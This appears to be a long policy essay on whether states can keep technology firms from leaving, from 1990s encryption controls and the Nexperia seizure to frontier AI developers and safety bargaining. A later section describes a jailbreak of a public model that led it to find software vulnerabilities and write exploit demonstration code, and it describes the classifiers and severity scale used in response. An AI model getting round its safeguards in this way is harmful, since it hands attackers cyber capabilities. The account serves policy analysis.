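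Foreign competitors did not need American partners. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States and found that at least 167 of them used strong encryption. American companies used such figures to argue that the controls were costing them sales without depriving anyone of encryption.

The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and under the Commerce Department's control, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Development abroad was only one reason for the change. By then a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, a federal appeals panel had held that they violated free speech, and online shopping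 had made ordinary businesses need strong encryption. The threat of losing the industry probably mattered most as an argument for people who already wanted change, as talk of cryptocurrency firms going offshore did later.

US export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. For most of the 1990s, foreigners who used popular American software got weak encryption unless they went to some trouble to replace it, and intelligence agencies presumably benefited. Controls that people can partly evade may still be worth having if the state needs only a few years of advantage.

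### Nexperia: taking control of a company

In 2025 the Dutch government went further than payment or prohibition and took control of decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes billions of cheap, simple chips, and most cars contain hundreds of them. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips, but Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, had owned it since 2019. Nexperia etched much of its silicon in Hamburg and Manchester and sent about 70 per cent of its output to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging.

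Dutch officials feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving Nexperia's European operations to China. According to press reports, they believed he had transferred chip designs and planned to ship equipment from Hamburg. American pressure added to the urgency. Washington had put Wingtech on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies at least half owned by a firm on the list. American officials had said in June, according to Dutch court papers, that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption.

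On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used this way before. For up to a year he could block or reverse any decision by Nexperia that threatened the supply of its products, including a transfer of assets or the dismissal of an executive. The next day other Nexperia managers asked an Amsterdam court to intervene, and the court suspended Zhang. On 7 October it put nearly all the shares under an administrator's control and appointed a director with a casting vote, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it.

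China retaliated on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting finished chips. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it elsewhere in North America, and German manufacturers warned of stoppages. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from Nijmegen, and the head office stopped sending it silicon, so each government controlled half of the company and neither half could make much without the other.

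The two governments did not resolve the dispute alone. After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, the United States suspended its wider ownership rule for a year and China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its export ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force because they rested on company law and on Zhang's alleged conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of the company's management and kept Zhang out of his post.

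The Netherlands may have achieved its narrow aim, since Zhang lost the power to move the European factories' equipment and designs. But after the intervention, Nexperia's Chinese and European halves were looking for ways to operate without each other. Dutch ministers seem to have underestimated how much of the company lay outside their reach. Nexperia's packaging plants gave China the same kind of leverage over the company that Manus's founders gave it over Manus. China also had less to lose, because it could release chips to its own carmakers while withholding them from Europe's.

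### What a barrier can hold, and what it costs

Exit barriers work best on machines. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines weigh more than 150 tonnes, take dozens of containers to ship and need the company's engineers to keep them running. The Dutch government has never let ASML send one to China, and nobody has smuggled one out. A state can also control factories, land and a company's access to local customers, though as Nexperia found, a factory is of limited use if the next step of production happens in another country.

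Governments can stop people from leaving more easily than they can bring them back, but they differ greatly in how far they will go to keep them. China stopped two founders from travelling, although it had not charged them with a crime. Most democracies cannot do that to an engineer who has broken no law, so they restrict what the engineer may share abroad. These restrictions are hard to enforce because nobody can inspect a conversation in another country. They mainly deter people who expect to come home or whose employers have something to lose in the home country.

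Prohibition is weakest against published ideas and copied code. The encryption controls failed once foreigners could read the mathematics and download the programs. Unpublished know-how spreads more slowly, because a team may need years to learn how to run a difficult process and a manual does not contain all of it. A state can therefore keep most of this knowledge by keeping most of the team. How well American controls would hold the researchers, chips and model weights of a departing AI developer likewise depends on how much of what it has is published or easily copied and how much is know-how that stays with its team.

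The harm from a barrier comes mostly later and is hard to see. A firm that expects the state to close its exit may never build, as in the earlier data centre example. Gordon describes this happening in China after officials stopped the share listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020 and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York in 2021. The two actions chilled China's technology sector for years, and Manus helped to end that chill. The April 2026 order put the recovery at some risk.

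A large state can offset part of the loss with domestic capital. On 8 October 2026 Manus's parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. Its revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of about $500 million by June, five times the figure when Meta bought it. The founders had lost their American buyer, and few countries could have replaced that buyer's money so quickly. A small state that frightened off foreign investors would probably have to pay far more to keep its next promising company, as the Netherlands did with ASML.

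## Could a frontier AI developer leave the United States?

OpenAI has threatened to leave Europe and has reportedly considered leaving California. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because the federal government can restrict most of what a developer would want to take with it.

### OpenAI's threats to Europe and California

In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the draft went too far. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that he reversed himself two days later, writing that the company had no plans to leave. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained".

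The EU made no visible concession in return. Negotiators softened some duties on AI developers late in 2023, but France, Germany and Italy were pressing for this to help their own start-ups. Time magazine later reported that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials for changes in 2022, well before Altman's remark. The threat was never very credible, because it meant abandoning one of the world's richest markets and OpenAI showed no sign of preparing to leave.

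The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. The company wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, and investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan because a charity controlled OpenAI. OpenAI denied that it intended to leave.

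In October the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions that included the charity keeping control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if California sued. The talk of leaving probably contributed little to the approval, because a move would not have ended California's claim to supervise charitable assets built up there, and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, would still have had to review the plan.

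A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin needs no export licence. It keeps its banks and investors and can go on using the same data centres. California can't forbid the move, and Tesla made a similar one in 2021.

### The argument that Washington would block a departure

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape the US government's power. Such a company would have to move or replace its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because any American supplier it still relied on would give the government leverage over it.

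The president could block the movement of chips and money without a vote in Congress. A developer could not leave secretly, since moving would involve hundreds or thousands of employees and very large payments. If it left its American assets behind, it would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Redwood concludes that developers cannot use relocation as leverage.

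Blocking a departure would also be easier than nationalising the company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and Congress has let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse.

### Chips and cloud computing

Redwood's argument is strongest on chips. Shipping them out of the country is an export even if the owner is also the recipient, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports. The Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

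The United States would probably need new restrictions to block a developer's move to a friendly country. The chip rules of October 2023 required licences for exports to China and several dozen other countries, but not to most American allies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended the requirement to much of the world, but the Commerce Department chose not to enforce it. The department can impose new licence requirements quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, now needed a licence for China.

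Redwood cites the controls on Huawei as a precedent. Those controls stopped American companies from supplying a Chinese one, whereas here the government would stop an American company from moving its own equipment. The law's wording covers both, but a court would be considering a new use of it.

Smuggling is not a realistic alternative. Redwood notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 2,000 chips a batch, moving one million would take 500 shipments.

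Buying new chips abroad would not be much easier. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the factories that make them in Taiwan rely on American equipment and software. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with such technology. In 2020 it used the rule to make TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, stop producing advanced chips for Huawei.

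A developer could instead rent computing power, but the main suppliers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are American. Redwood states that almost all of their AI data centres are in the United States, though it says it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing takes place. The supplier's nationality may matter more than the data centre's location, because the US government can give Microsoft orders about a data centre in Norway. In November 2026 the administration issued rules to limit China's remote use of advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). Having regulated remote access for this purpose, it could do so for others.

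### Money and emergency powers

For control over money, Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A deliberate violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

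Nearly any relocation would involve foreign interests, since the company would have to lease offices abroad, pay foreign suppliers and transfer patents to a foreign subsidiary. Courts have broadly read the foreign-interest requirement in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, even though it was an American corporation. Presidents also used IEEPA to keep export control rules in force for most of the years between 1994 and 2018, after the export statute had expired.

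The government would have a harder time showing that the threat came from abroad, because an American company would be making the decision to leave. It could argue that the danger was foreign control of powerful AI. Courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment on such matters. Congress can end an emergency, but the president can veto its resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses.

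The powers have limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas stopping a company from leaving would be an outright restriction. The Act's text supports this reply, because it lists the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions and does not mention taxes. But in 2012 a charity in Oregon partly won a challenge to an asset freeze. The federal appeals court that also covers San Francisco held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant and given the charity better notice of its reasons. An AI company whose accounts were frozen would rely on that ruling.

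Redwood adds that a company that left would lose access to every large international bank that does business in the United States. Only sanctions would cause this, since Spotify and ASML have their headquarters in Europe and use American banks and stock exchanges without difficulty. If Washington imposed sanctions, most banks would comply, and the company would struggle even to pay its staff.

Americans can invest in a French or British AI company today because the Treasury's restrictions on outbound investment mainly target China. Redwood points out that a president based those restrictions on IEEPA, so a later president could try to extend them.

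### Model weights and staff

A developer could copy its model weights abroad in minutes, but Redwood states that doing so would be illegal. Whether it was legal was uncertain until June 2026, when the Commerce Department first asserted jurisdiction over an AI model. A developer could still challenge that jurisdiction in court.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a poor tool for controlling model weights, because it does not let the president restrict "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's attempt to use the Act against TikTok. No court has decided whether confidential model weights count as informational material. The exception doesn't protect items that the government already controls for export on national security grounds, so officials would do better to use export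 controls.

Whether the First Amendment protects the distribution of model weights is also unsettled. A federal appeals panel found in the 1990s that controls on encryption source code violated free speech. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay that there is no general right to distribute model weights, partly because people do not use them to communicate with one another.

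Export rules generally do not cover published information, so a developer could in theory remove its weights from their scope by posting them online. PGP's supporters did much the same with printed source code, but they wanted everyone to have the program. A company that published its best model would be giving it to every competitor.

The government has much less power over staff. IEEPA does not cover transactions ordinarily connected with travel. Citizens have a constitutional right to go abroad, although in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of a former intelligence officer's passport on national security grounds. No law lets the government order an engineer to stay in a job.

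The government can restrict the help that people give once they are abroad. Congress has authorized controls on Americans' work for foreigners in listed areas such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. In October 2022 the Commerce Department used this authority to restrict Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China, and some Americans left their jobs there. No comparable rule stops an American from joining an AI company in London. Researchers who took unpublished methods with them might still violate export controls or trade secret law.

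Redwood accepts that people could leave with their own savings but doubts that they remember enough to compete with the companies they left. That doubt is probably justified for the first year or two. Over a longer period, a group that included most of the people who designed a training process could rebuild much of it if someone supplied the chips.

### Whether a president would use these powers

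A president with the power to block a departure might not use it. Redwood expects broad support for blocking one, because both parties treat AI leadership as a national security issue. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it a "national security imperative", and the government has since taken a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.

Yet the same administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which suggests it may put business interests first. Redwood replies that these sales keep profits and jobs in the United States and that the government can stop them later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. The distinction is persuasive, but it does not show what a president would do. No president has used emergency powers to stop an American company from moving its headquarters. When American companies moved their legal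 homes abroad to reduce their taxes, the Treasury responded by changing tax rules.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that even a hostile government may not want a developer to leave, since officials were soon seeking the company's next model.

Courts might overturn an order that punished a company for its political views. Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon's measures within a month. But a relocation could take years and would depend on banks, landlords, cloud companies and thousands of employees. If a freeze lasted even a few weeks, suppliers might suspend service and staff might accept other jobs. A government could therefore defeat a move even if courts later overturned the order.

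### Leaving gradually or starting again

A developer might try to avoid a confrontation by leaving gradually, without announcing it. It could hire its next thousand researchers in London, rent its next data centre in Norway and eventually keep only a small office in San Francisco. Manus moved its core business from Beijing to Singapore in steps before the Chinese government intervened.

Redwood expects gradual moves to provoke a strong reaction too. It points to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required American companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Officials can also attach conditions to data centres abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI joined a project to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which depended on chips that needed American export licences. Such a data centre can serve more users without making its owner less dependent on the US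 government.

Researchers could also resign and start a new company elsewhere. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the US government did not object. A new company has no American parent and no model weights to take out of the country. But it still needs American chips and starts years behind in computing power and customers.

The United States is least able to prevent an exit by researchers, but this gives the existing developer little leverage because the company itself would not be leaving. An executive could warn officials that a bad law would make staff resign, which would be more believable than a threat to move the headquarters. However, the company would be one of the main losers if they did resign.

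### What another country could offer

In late 2026 no other country could offer a departing developer enough capital and computing power without itself depending on the United States. In the opinion article *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, the business consultant Toma (2026) argues that a company that moved to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud providers. He puts the American share of frontier computing power at roughly three-quarters and says that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that of the EU. He gives no sources for these figures, but the research group Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group had identified.

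The European Commission proposed laws in June 2026 to build up the EU's own cloud, AI and chip industries. ICLE, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, thinks Europe cannot realistically insulate itself from foreign providers of the most important cloud and AI services. Even if the laws succeed, they will take years to produce data centres on the scale a frontier developer needs.

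The Gulf states have money and energy, but they too need American permission to buy the best chips. China is more independent of the US government but has less access to advanced chips, and a founder who left America to escape state control would probably not choose it.

A friendly host government might try to protect the developer from American pressure. The EU tried something similar in 2018, when it forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions on Iran that the United States had restored. Many companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market. A government would probably fight harder for a frontier developer than for trade with Iran. But the developer would first have to survive the move, and it would then depend on a host government that could make its own demands.

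### Approaches from Britain and Austria

Governments abroad have already tried to benefit from Anthropic's disputes with Washington. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that British officials hoped to persuade the company to expand in London, possibly with a second stock market listing there. Later that month, Anthropic announced a new London office with room for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff in the city. The company may well have planned the office before the officials became involved. Either way, the office expanded its presence abroad without moving anything out of the United States.

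Austria made a much more ambitious proposal after the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. He urged EU governments to look into giving the company a base in Europe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

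Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values. But Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that he did not explain how this could happen and that he acknowledged people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

On 15 June, before Pröll's letter, Virkkunen said the American order showed Europe's need for "technological sovereignty" and urged quick action to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Hosting an American company that relied on American chips would do little to reduce that dependence.

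The United States lifted the restriction within weeks, which removed much of the urgency. By November, Anthropic had sold shares to the public in the United States. Austria's letter may have reminded American officials that restrictions can drive allies to look for alternatives, but it did not give Anthropic a place to relocate.

### A German start-up moves its parent company

Langdock, a Berlin start-up that gives businesses access to AI models, has moved its legal home out of the United States. An American company, Langdock Inc., owned all of the German company that runs the service until 2026, when a new German holding company took over the shares (Steiger, 2026, *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*). Langdock says that founders and employees based in Europe own 80 per cent of the group.

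Moving Langdock's parent company was expensive even though the business was already in Germany. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) reports that Langdock spent millions on the move and calls it highly unusual.

Steiger, a Swiss lawyer, found from Langdock's data-processing contract that the service still mainly uses American computing infrastructure and AI after the move. Langdock also still lists two American firms, General Catalyst and Y Combinator, as its most important venture investors, though Steiger could not establish what stake they now hold. He thinks most customers will not mind, because they want to use American AI with a clear conscience about regulation. Langdock does plan to invest in its own data centre, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026).

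Langdock's experience is weak evidence of whether the US government would let a frontier developer leave, because the government had no reason to care about a German company changing its legal home. It does show that such a change has little effect on its own. If OpenAI or Anthropic put a European company at the top of its group but kept its American staff and data centres, the US government would have nearly as much power over it as before.

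### The threatened penalties for data centres abroad

President Trump has suggested that the United States may penalise companies even for new investment abroad. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, he said that American companies that built AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" and "tremendous penalties". The Associated Press reports that he gave no details of enforcement and said he had not yet told his officials about the idea.

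It was unclear whether Trump meant to ban US companies from building data centres abroad or to tax them for it. In one answer quoted in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026), he said they would not be allowed to build abroad, then said they could but would be taxed. His only example was an unnamed company that wanted to build in Finland. Google had said in September that it would invest €13 billion in data centres there. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy.

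Trump did not name a legal authority, and a tax would be the hardest penalty for him to impose without Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Supreme Court's February ruling makes it very hard for a president to impose one under IEEPA. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so even Congress could not tax each chip that companies sent to Finland, though it could tax the income of their foreign data centres.

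The president could get a similar result by refusing export licences or by making other approvals depend on where a company builds. He might not need a sound legal basis if companies preferred to negotiate. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences, an arrangement many lawyers thought unconstitutional.

Developers also have growing reasons to build abroad. The Associated Press reports that communities across the United States have turned against data centres and that stricter regulation is likely. Trump urged those communities to demand payment from the companies instead of turning the companies away. If local opposition delays enough projects, even a developer that has no dispute with the federal government may find a foreign site attractive.

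### Anthropic's listing and spending commitments

Anthropic has strengthened its ties to the United States while its disputes with the government have continued. It went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

A US stock listing does not oblige a company to keep its headquarters in the country, as Spotify and ASML show. But it makes leaving quietly nearly impossible. The company must tell investors about major changes and risks, and shareholders would normally have to approve a new foreign parent. Many would object to a plan that risked sanctions.

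A new foreign parent might not change the company's tax status. At a value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than about $440 billion to bring its shareholders' stake in the merged company below the 80 per cent limit for inversions, and very few foreign companies are that large.

The spending commitments are a stronger tie. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports that the company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter, and about four times the €200 billion that the European Commission hoped in 2025 to mobilise for AI investment across the EU.

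Anthropic could not easily take its contracts for computing power abroad. Most of the suppliers are presumably American cloud and chip companies, and many of the data centres are or will be in the United States. If Anthropic moved and the US government cut off its access, the company might lose the computing power while arguing in court over how much it still owed.

The same commitments also give the government a reason not to mistreat the company. Suppliers that have borrowed money and started construction in expectation of Anthropic's payments would suffer if it failed, so they have reason to oppose its departure and to lobby against official measures that would damage its business. In Williamson's terms, the contracts act partly as hostages that bind both the company and the government.

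### Full relocation, partial relocation and growth abroad

A frontier developer very probably could not move its whole business out of the United States against the government's wishes and remain at the frontier. Redwood somewhat overstates how much current law prohibits, since several of the necessary restrictions would require new orders, some of which might fail in court. But a president could issue those orders faster than a company could move, and the company would still need American chips afterwards. Leaving is therefore worth far less to the company than staying, and under the outside option principle, such an option does not improve its terms.

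The answer could change if China or Europe developed a large supply of advanced chips made without American technology, or if the US government stopped caring whether a particular developer stayed. In the second case, the government would let the company leave, but threatening to leave would give it no leverage.

Partial relocation is feasible. A developer can move a research team to London, put some patents in a foreign subsidiary or train some models in a foreign data centre, as long as it obtains any licences it needs. This could protect part of its work from a hostile state government or an immigration crackdown. It gives less protection from the federal government, which could still pressure the American parent and its executives. The developer might even become more exposed, because two governments could then demand changes.

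Expanding abroad is the most credible option because it requires no abrupt break and can be profitable anyway. A developer that hires its next 1,000 people in Europe has begun using its alternative while still negotiating in Washington. The Nash split fits this case better, so even a modest foreign option can improve the developer's terms. Trump's threat of a tax suggests that he worries about such expansion, though he spoke of losing data centres to China, not of developers seeking leverage.

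A developer's leverage is limited to what officials expect to lose if it invests elsewhere. They may make concessions on visas, electricity or building permits to win the next data centre. They have less reason to give up a safety rule or a military demand to keep investment that would depend on American chips even if it moved abroad.

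## How mutual hold-up shapes safety bargaining

In safety bargaining, a developer and a state negotiate over tests, safeguards, release conditions and permitted uses of AI. In the United States, they do so under mutual hold-up. A frontier developer very probably could not relocate against the government's wishes, and the government cannot quickly replace the best models, so each side can hurt the other but neither can easily leave the relationship. Whether this leads to safer terms depends on what the government wants.

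### Which way exit leverage pushes

A firm that can leave is better able to resist any state demand, good or bad, and closing off its exit strengthens the state's position in either case. The option to leave weakens safety terms when the state wants stricter ones than the firm does, but it protects the firm's limits on how its product may be used when the state wants fewer of them. Signal's threats to leave helped it defend private messages, while Binance's moves helped it avoid rules on checking customers' identities.

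In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department wanted the company to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. A law that kept Anthropic from leaving would have given the government more leverage both to loosen safeguards and to tighten them, so people who favour such laws on safety grounds should also consider what else a government might demand.

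In the bargain worth 100 from the earlier examples, the firm's exit option is worth 40 and the state's alternative is worth 10, so the Nash split gives the firm 65 and the state 35. A safeguard that costs the firm 10 and is worth 30 to the state creates a joint gain of 20, so the two sides will adopt it if they can pay each other. The state pays the firm 20, which leaves the firm with 75 and the state with 45. If the state had already closed the exit, the firm would have started with 45 and the state with 55, and the safeguard and the same payment would raise these to 55 and 65. Leverage changes how much each side gets, but the firm adopts the safeguard either way. The economist Ronald Coase made the general form of this argument in 1960.

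Such payments are often impossible, since a legislature will seldom pay a company each time it passes a safety rule. Suppose the state can't raise the firm's 65 to compensate it for the safeguard but demands the safeguard anyway, which leaves the firm with 55. If leaving is worth 40 to the firm, it accepts and the state's share rises from 35 to 65. If leaving is worth 60, the firm leaves and the state gets only its alternative of 10. A state that doesn't know which case it faces could gain 30 or lose 25, so it should make the demand if it thinks the chance of departure is below about 55 per cent.

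The same arithmetic applies when the state wants to remove a safeguard. A firm that would lose 10 by letting the military use its model without limits will agree if leaving is worth 40, but will leave if doing so is worth 60.

The figure of 30 is also only what officials think the safeguard is worth, so more leverage for the state improves safety only if the officials using it want safety. If the public would gain 30 from the safeguard but officials care about only 5 of that gain, they will not pay a firm 10 to adopt it.

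### A jailbreak, a phone call and 90 minutes

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Anthropic warned at the launch that probably no developer could rule out jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around such safeguards.

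Officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

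Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

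The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly.

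After the 90 minutes passed, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Anthropic had refused a request by telephone, but it obeyed this legal order and took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

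#### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The order treated access by a foreign national inside the United States as a deemed export. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately.

Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many businesses build AI models into their own tools, so a foreign employee may use a model without ever logging in to it. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that controls on the model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

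### How serious the danger was

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

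Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

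Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is more convincing than the officials', because a technique that yields only what older models already provide adds little danger. But its tests don't address the suspicion that a hostile group had gained access to Mythos itself, which had fewer safeguards. If officials had good evidence of that, they had a reason to act against Mythos, but a weaker reason to withdraw Fable from the public.

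The legal basis was also in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries but applied it to foreigners everywhere. His other authority was a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. A customer who types a question never receives the model's weights or source code, and the regulator had earlier declined to treat potential access to a technology, by itself, as a release of it. The department could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves collecting its replies in bulk. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

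Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. Even a legally weak order gave the government leverage, because Anthropic would have lost sales of its best product throughout any lawsuit.

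### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The staff were due to meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June and had further meetings planned at the CIA and with the White House science adviser, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

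The two sides then started to discuss how to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker must do to use it
- how easily others can find it

A scale like this gives officials a reason to accept a safeguard that is strong but imperfect.

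On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 listed organisations. Mayer Brown quotes a description of them as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconvenienced customers. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

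The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to have its own staff help them. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it was a new concession.

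Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also reserved the department's right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the letter set no criteria for restoring the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

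### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American AI company before a release. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and received the officials' comments. In a memo to staff quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer.

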